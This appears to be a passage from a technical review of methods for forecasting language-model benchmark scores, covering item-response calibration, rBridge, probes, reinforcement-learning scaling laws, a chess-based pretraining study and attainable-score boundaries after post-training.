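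The comparison uses only decision accuracy, so it doesn't show how close the forecasts came to the actual scores. The best version predicts the probability of the right option, and converting that to an accuracy would require another link function.

The paper reports a 99.9% reduction in evaluation questions, from 37,682 to 50. But it uses 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks, or 500 in total, which makes the reduction 98.7%. Calibration also requires full results for the models from five of the 25 datasets. Including those, the reduction for the whole study would be about 79%, although a developer could reuse the calibration later. Using fewer questions doesn't reduce the cost of training the ladder, which is usually much larger than the cost of evaluation.

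Calibrated questions also let the team predict a model's results on ARC-Challenge from its answers to the easier ARC-Easy, because abilities estimated from the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. As with hints on GSM8K, easier questions provide information about harder ones. But the method still requires other models' results on the harder questions, so it can't handle an entirely new benchmark.

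In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) also predict results for individual questions. They train a small network, or probe, to predict how often a checkpoint will answer a question correctly from the checkpoint's internal activity on that question. On a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, their best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a fit based on loss. AUROC measures how well a method separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a probe takes about three minutes, compared with an hour for a full evaluation. Probes trained on early checkpoints also work on later ones, but they need the later checkpoint to make each prediction, so they can speed up evaluation but can't forecast a model's accuracy before it is trained.

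### rBridge: scoring a frontier model's reasoning

Small models' accuracy on reasoning benchmarks can be misleading. As a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on more data, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, tended to fall, while larger models improved steadily. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) shows that measuring loss on well-chosen text can recover a trend.

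Their method, rBridge, scores a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one:

1. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question. The team keeps the reasoning and discards the final answer.
2. The small model processes this text, and the team records its loss on every token.
3. They weight each loss by GPT-4o's own confidence in that token and take the average.

If the small model gives token i a probability pᵢ, and GPT-4o gave it qᵢ, then

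rBridge = average of wᵢ·(−log pᵢ), with wᵢ = (qᵢ − q_min)/(q_max − q_min)

The weights run from 0 for the token GPT-4o was least confident in to 1 for the token it was most confident in. They should reduce the influence of arbitrary wording and formatting. GPT-4o's reasoning is also closer to ordinary text than many benchmarks' answers are, and the average loss on it was 75% lower across five benchmarks.

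Koh and colleagues measured a 1-billion-parameter model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They fitted curves that map these measurements to the accuracy of larger models after the same number of tokens. The table shows the average error over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Measure on the 1B model | Error for 13B model | Error for 32B model |
|---|---|---|
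| Accuracy | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Loss on GPT-4o's reasoning, without weights | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| rBridge | 1.38 | 1.48 |

The 19.8 comes mostly from one failed fit on MATH500. Changing the text accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the weights add less than a tenth of a point.

These errors don't measure how well rBridge would forecast a model that hasn't been trained yet. The team repeatedly held out three of the 15 points and predicted them from the other 12, so the larger model had to be trained already, and most of the held-out points lay between known ones.

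Another experiment is closer to a real forecast. The team fitted curves relating a 1-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, then applied them to a new dataset on which they had trained both sizes for a trillion tokens. The forecasts below are accuracies in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, and they use only the small model's results on the new dataset.

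| Benchmark | Old dataset, actual | New dataset, actual | New dataset, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 10.2 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 54.3 |

The average error was 2.5 points, half the 5.0-point error from assuming that the new dataset would give the same scores as the old one. The forecasts also identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks. They extrapolate to new data at a size where the developer already has a model, and one new dataset is too few to establish how often the method works.

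rBridge can rank datasets using very small models. On DataDecide, it used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to put up to 80.8% of dataset pairs in the right order for a 1.2-billion-parameter target model, averaged over ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The other measures tested needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to match rBridge's results.

### Eighty ways to score a solution

Patel and colleagues extended this idea to use only the text of an expert's solution, without the stronger model's probabilities. The expert can therefore be a person or a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. For each of the last 1,000 tokens, they calculate ten statistics, such as the loss and whether the expert's token is among the candidate model's five most likely. They average each statistic in eight ways to get 80 measures. Some averages give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens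 where the candidate's predictions are uncertain.

They used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A weighted combination had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge.

The gap overstates the advantage of the new measures. The team chose the weights using the actual scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then ranked all 18 models on two others. Loss and rBridge didn't use those scores. The best single measure, selected in the same way as the weights, had a correlation of 0.54. For the models with known scores, averaging accuracy on the four benchmarks might also rank them well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

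On DataDecide, the best measure ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The team picked this measure from the 80 after seeing the results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new datasets.

In the team's forecasts from early checkpoints, the new measures had an average error of 2.4 points, less than half of the errors from general loss and compute, but they did best on only five of the ten benchmarks. The test appears to use the measures' actual values at the final checkpoint, as it does for loss, which would make it a test of the second stage alone. In a separate test on harder reasoning benchmarks, the measures could be predicted over a fourfold increase in training, with errors of about 3% of their range. Patel and colleagues haven't yet combined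 the two stages to forecast accuracy on those benchmarks.

It is also unclear which tokens matter most. rBridge emphasizes tokens that GPT-4o was confident about. The single measure that Patel and colleagues' procedure selected most often for ranking reasoning models emphasizes rare tokens, but their best one for ranking datasets emphasizes common tokens. A developer with a new task would have to test the measures on similar tasks to choose one.

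### Which comparisons with two-stage forecasts are fair

| Method | Extra data needed | Extrapolation tested | Prediction | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuNeu | Many past runs and the first 20% of the target run | Up to 5 times the training, same run | Score with a range | Low: a network with 20 million parameters |
| Item response laws | Other models' results on every question | Smaller models to 1 billion parameters | Ranking of datasets | High: an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question |
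| rBridge | A strong model's reasoning and token probabilities | Under 100 million parameters to 1.2 billion; new data at 7 billion | Ranking of datasets; score | Medium: a weighted loss |
| Patel and colleagues' measures | Text of expert solutions, and known scores for choosing a measure | Under 100 million parameters to 1 billion; 18 times the training, same run | Ranking of models or datasets; score | Medium for one measure, low for a combination |

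Truong and colleagues make the fairest comparison with a two-stage fit. Both methods use the same ladder models and extrapolate to the same targets, although the item response method also benefits from calibration on other datasets. But the comparison covers only rankings, and DataDecide had already shown that two-stage forecasts rank datasets no better than a single small model does. Hu and colleagues' comparison is less fair because the methods have different inputs. Patel and colleagues compare their measures with general loss and compute, but not with task loss, and Koh and colleagues don't include a two-stage forecast.

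None of these studies shows that its method is better than task loss at forecasting a larger model's score before that model is trained. The OLMo 2 ladder could be used to test rBridge and similar measures without any new training. Researchers would score the sixteen small models on worked solutions, use the results in place of task loss in both stages, and compare the new forecasts with the published ones for the 7B, 13B and 32B models. ARC-Challenge would be an especially useful benchmark because its published forecasts had the largest errors.

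## Forecasting scores after post-training

Nearly all the forecasts so far concern pretrained models, which only continue text. Developers usually train these models further before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Headline scores come from the finished model, so forecasting them also requires predicting the effect of this further training.

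The effect of post-training on scores depends on the benchmark. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with the best post-trained models built on the same compute. The pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on the hardest problems in the MATH competition set.

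### Chess as a test case

To learn how pretraining affects the results of RL, researchers need many combinations of the two, which takes a great deal of compute with ordinary language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead:

1. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the whole vocabulary has 81.
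2. They fine-tuned the models on puzzles. The model first writes out several possible continuations, in moves rather than words, and then gives its answer.
3. They ran RL on other puzzles. The model earns a reward of 1 if every move in its solution is correct and 0 otherwise.

The team ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They counted RL compute as ten operations per parameter per token: two to generate each attempt, two to score it with a reference copy of the model, and six to update the parameters. The main measure is pass@1 on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which is the share that a model solves in one attempt.

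### A straight line for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had already described how one model improves during RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the RL compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets the steepness. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results out to 100,000.

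Most of the chess runs ended before they approached a ceiling, so the data couldn't determine R_max. Shen and colleagues therefore used the tangent to this curve, a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute:

R(C) = R_ref + B·(log₁₀ C − 20)

R_ref is the pass rate at 10^20 FLOPs of RL, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The line is only a local approximation, since a pass rate can't rise above 100%.

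The team then predicted both constants from pretraining. With L as the loss on held-out human games, the first formula is

R_ref = 0.031 + 129.9·e^(−12.85L)

This formula has the same form as the one Gadre and colleagues used to relate general loss to average error. It gives a pass rate of 24% at a loss of 0.50 and 27% at 0.49, so an error of 0.01 in the loss forecast changes the predicted pass rate by about 3 percentage points. The team's formula for pretraining loss had a typical fitting error of about 0.01.

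The slope B depends on the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, on model size. Across refits of the law that each left out one model size, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to B, while a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### How well pretraining loss predicted the results

Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and pass rate was −0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of RL and −0.99 at 10^20.

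The rise to 0.99 is less informative than it looks because the smallest models' values at 10^20 FLOPs are extrapolated. Given the limits on run length and response length, no 20-million-parameter run can have reached even 10^19 FLOPs of RL, so those values come from extending the fitted lines at least tenfold. The lines also tend to have higher slopes for models with more pretraining, so extending them could strengthen the correlation with loss.

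Predictions of the measured pass rates are better evidence. The errors below are root mean squares, in percentage points.

| Runs left out of the fit | Pretraining loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured | 1.0 |
| One run at a time | Predicted from size and data | 1.9 |
| One model size at a time | Predicted from size and data | 2.4 |
| All 680-million-parameter runs | Predicted from size and data | 4.8 |

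Using a predicted loss nearly doubled the error, much as first-stage errors carried over into accuracy forecasts for pretrained models. Only the last row applies the law to models larger than those it was fitted on, at 3.3 times the size, and it has the largest error.

The law also predicts a run's overall level better than its progress. With predicted loss, the median R² within a run was −0.86, so for most runs a flat line at the run's average would have fitted better. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs barely changed during RL, which makes R² very sensitive to small errors.

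### How far the chess result reaches

The team repeated the experiment with text, using a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained mostly on mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same kind of fine-tuning and RL. Again, lower pretraining loss went with higher pass rates, and models with more pretraining improved faster.

This supports the general pattern, but it's a weak test of loss as a predictor. All 14 checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so loss, tokens and compute change together, and almost any measure that improves steadily during training would predict the results. The team also didn't forecast scores for a larger text model.

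The link between loss and test results is also unusually direct in chess, because the pretraining data consists of the same kind of moves as the test. Loss on human games is therefore closer to a task loss than loss on web pages would be for a programming benchmark. Earlier sections showed that the link between general loss and benchmark results shifts with the training data, and the chess experiment does not test whether RL removes that shift.

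Some evidence suggests that pretraining perplexity can be a poor guide to accuracy after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares models of the same size that were pretrained differently. On commonsense reasoning, choosing the better of two models by perplexity was wrong 69.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The best alternative measure reduced that to 31.3%.

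Benchmark scores before post-training can also be a poor guide to scores after it. In one group of checkpoints in *No Second Run* (2026), the top-ranked base model fell to third after fine-tuning, and the sixth rose to first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), however, checkpoints that solved more problems within several attempts before RL generally also solved more after it.

Finally, the score after post-training depends on the RL recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of one model from 52% to 61% just by using higher numerical precision in its last layer. Two developers who start from the same pretrained model can therefore get quite different scores, and pretraining loss can't predict that difference.

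### Why bits per byte failed on post-trained families

A developer might instead fit the two stages to a family of finished models rather than pretrained ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the first stage on Qwen and Gemma models, using bits per byte on worked solutions as the task loss. They held out the largest model of each family, fitted a power law to the others, and found that bits per byte followed model size much less cleanly than in the Delphi ladder. In three of the four families, the fitted floor E fell to zero, the lowest value allowed. They concluded that the two-stage method was infeasible for these families.

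There are at least two possible reasons. Models in a released family may differ in more than scale, unlike the Delphi models. Post-training may also change how a model writes, so that it gives a lower probability to someone else's solution even as it gets better at solving problems itself. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and each fit estimated three constants from only four or five models.

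Measuring the base model avoids the second problem. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well models would fix software bugs as agents after post-training. Base models can hardly use the tools this requires, so they score near zero. The team took successful attempts by strong agents, reran the tests after every code change, and found the first action that made the tests pass. They then measured each base model's loss on that action, in bits per byte.

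Across ten pairs of base and finished models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The correlation was −0.394 for HumanEval, an older programming test. But Yu and colleagues predict how existing models rank, not the score that a planned amount of compute will produce.

### Hinted forecasts on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam

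Hints, which help small models reach scores above zero, worked better than bits per byte on the post-trained families. Van Adrichem and colleagues used them on two difficult tests: 60 problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They fitted accuracy to model size and hint level, then averaged the forecasts from masked and truncated solutions.

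Including the Delphi forecasts on GSM8K, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points for a sigmoid fitted to unhinted scores. Hints gave the better forecast of the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 on AIME, with only the two smallest models in the fit:

| Forecast for the 32-billion-parameter model | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid without hints | 88.2 |
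| With hints | 3.0 |

The actual score was about 12%, so a forecast of zero would have been 76 points closer than the sigmoid's. In the team's more heavily sampled results, the 14-billion-parameter model scored within 2 points of the 32-billion one, so a developer who had already trained the smaller model could also have made a good forecast by assuming the larger one would score the same.

The choice of tests also favored hints. The main results leave out combinations in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has more usable data. They include only those Humanity's Last Exam questions for which an existing model could write a correct solution. Logit mixing, the most accurate hint on Delphi, forecast poorly here, partly because most families lack a suitable outside teacher.

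These forecasts measure scale by parameter count, so they can help predict the score of a family's largest model from the scores of its smaller ones, but they don't show how that score would change with more pretraining data or more RL.

### Forecasting what is attainable

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how high scores reach among post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and evaluated another 2,400 open models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute so that 98% of models should score below it.

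The fit uses a lopsided penalty known as pinball loss. If a model's score is above the curve, each point of distance adds 0.98 to the penalty, and if it is below, each point adds only 0.02. This pushes the curve toward the top of the data. At 10^24 FLOPs, the fitted boundaries are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| BBH | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% |
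| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

The team didn't use the highest score at each level of compute because one odd model can determine it. One fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The highest score also tends to be higher for popular base models simply because more people fine-tune them.

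A developer can use the boundary to judge whether a target score is realistic for a given compute budget, but not as the expected score of one planned model. The boundary is estimated from many teams' attempts at post-training, and by design nearly all of them score below it.

The team tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even an error of that size matters, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models as intended scored above the boundary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The tests stayed within the range of compute covered by the fit, so they show that the boundary is stable over time but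 not that it extrapolates to larger models.

### Why the mathematics boundary kept moving

The boundary for the hardest MATH problems shifted over time. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose only from 15% to 52%.

Better post-training is a likely cause. It can teach a model to work through mathematics problems more reliably, while answering knowledge questions depends more on what the model learned in pretraining. The horizontal axis also leaves out RL compute, so the boundary rises when developers use more of it without changing the base model. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

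But the jump from 3% to 94% overstates the effect of post-training, because it compares models of the same size rather than the same training compute. Later models of that size may have been pretrained on far more tokens and more mathematical text. When Zhang and colleagues plotted newer models against compute, the MATH boundary rose mainly for high-compute models, with little sign of improvement for those with less compute. Better post-training methods may therefore need a strong base model.

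The shift is large enough to matter when using the table above. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOPs, the compute-based boundary is 54% and the late size-based boundary is 94%. A forecast fitted mostly to older post-training methods can therefore be off by 40 points even if the pretraining compute is correct.

### The untested link

The chain from compute to a released model's score has several links, and researchers have tested them separately.

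| Link | Test | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute to pretraining loss | Marin's registered Delphi forecast | 300 times the compute |
| RL compute to pass rate, for one pretrained model | Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 2 times the GPU-hours |
| Pretraining loss to pass rate after RL | Shen and colleagues, chess | 3.3 times the model size |
| Pretraining compute to a released language model's score | None of these studies | – |

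The third link has the weakest evidence of the links that have been tested, because the only extrapolation to larger models was in chess. None of these studies has forecast a larger language model's post-trained score from a ladder of smaller models that all share the same pretraining and post-training recipe.

The Delphi models would suit such a test. Researchers could apply the same fine-tuning and RL to each of the smaller models, fit the law, and register a forecast for the 25-billion-parameter model before post-training it. Repeating the experiment with a second pretraining mix would show whether the relation between loss and accuracy still depends on the pretraining data after RL. Small models that never solve a problem would get no reward, so the RL tasks would have to include some they can sometimes solve.
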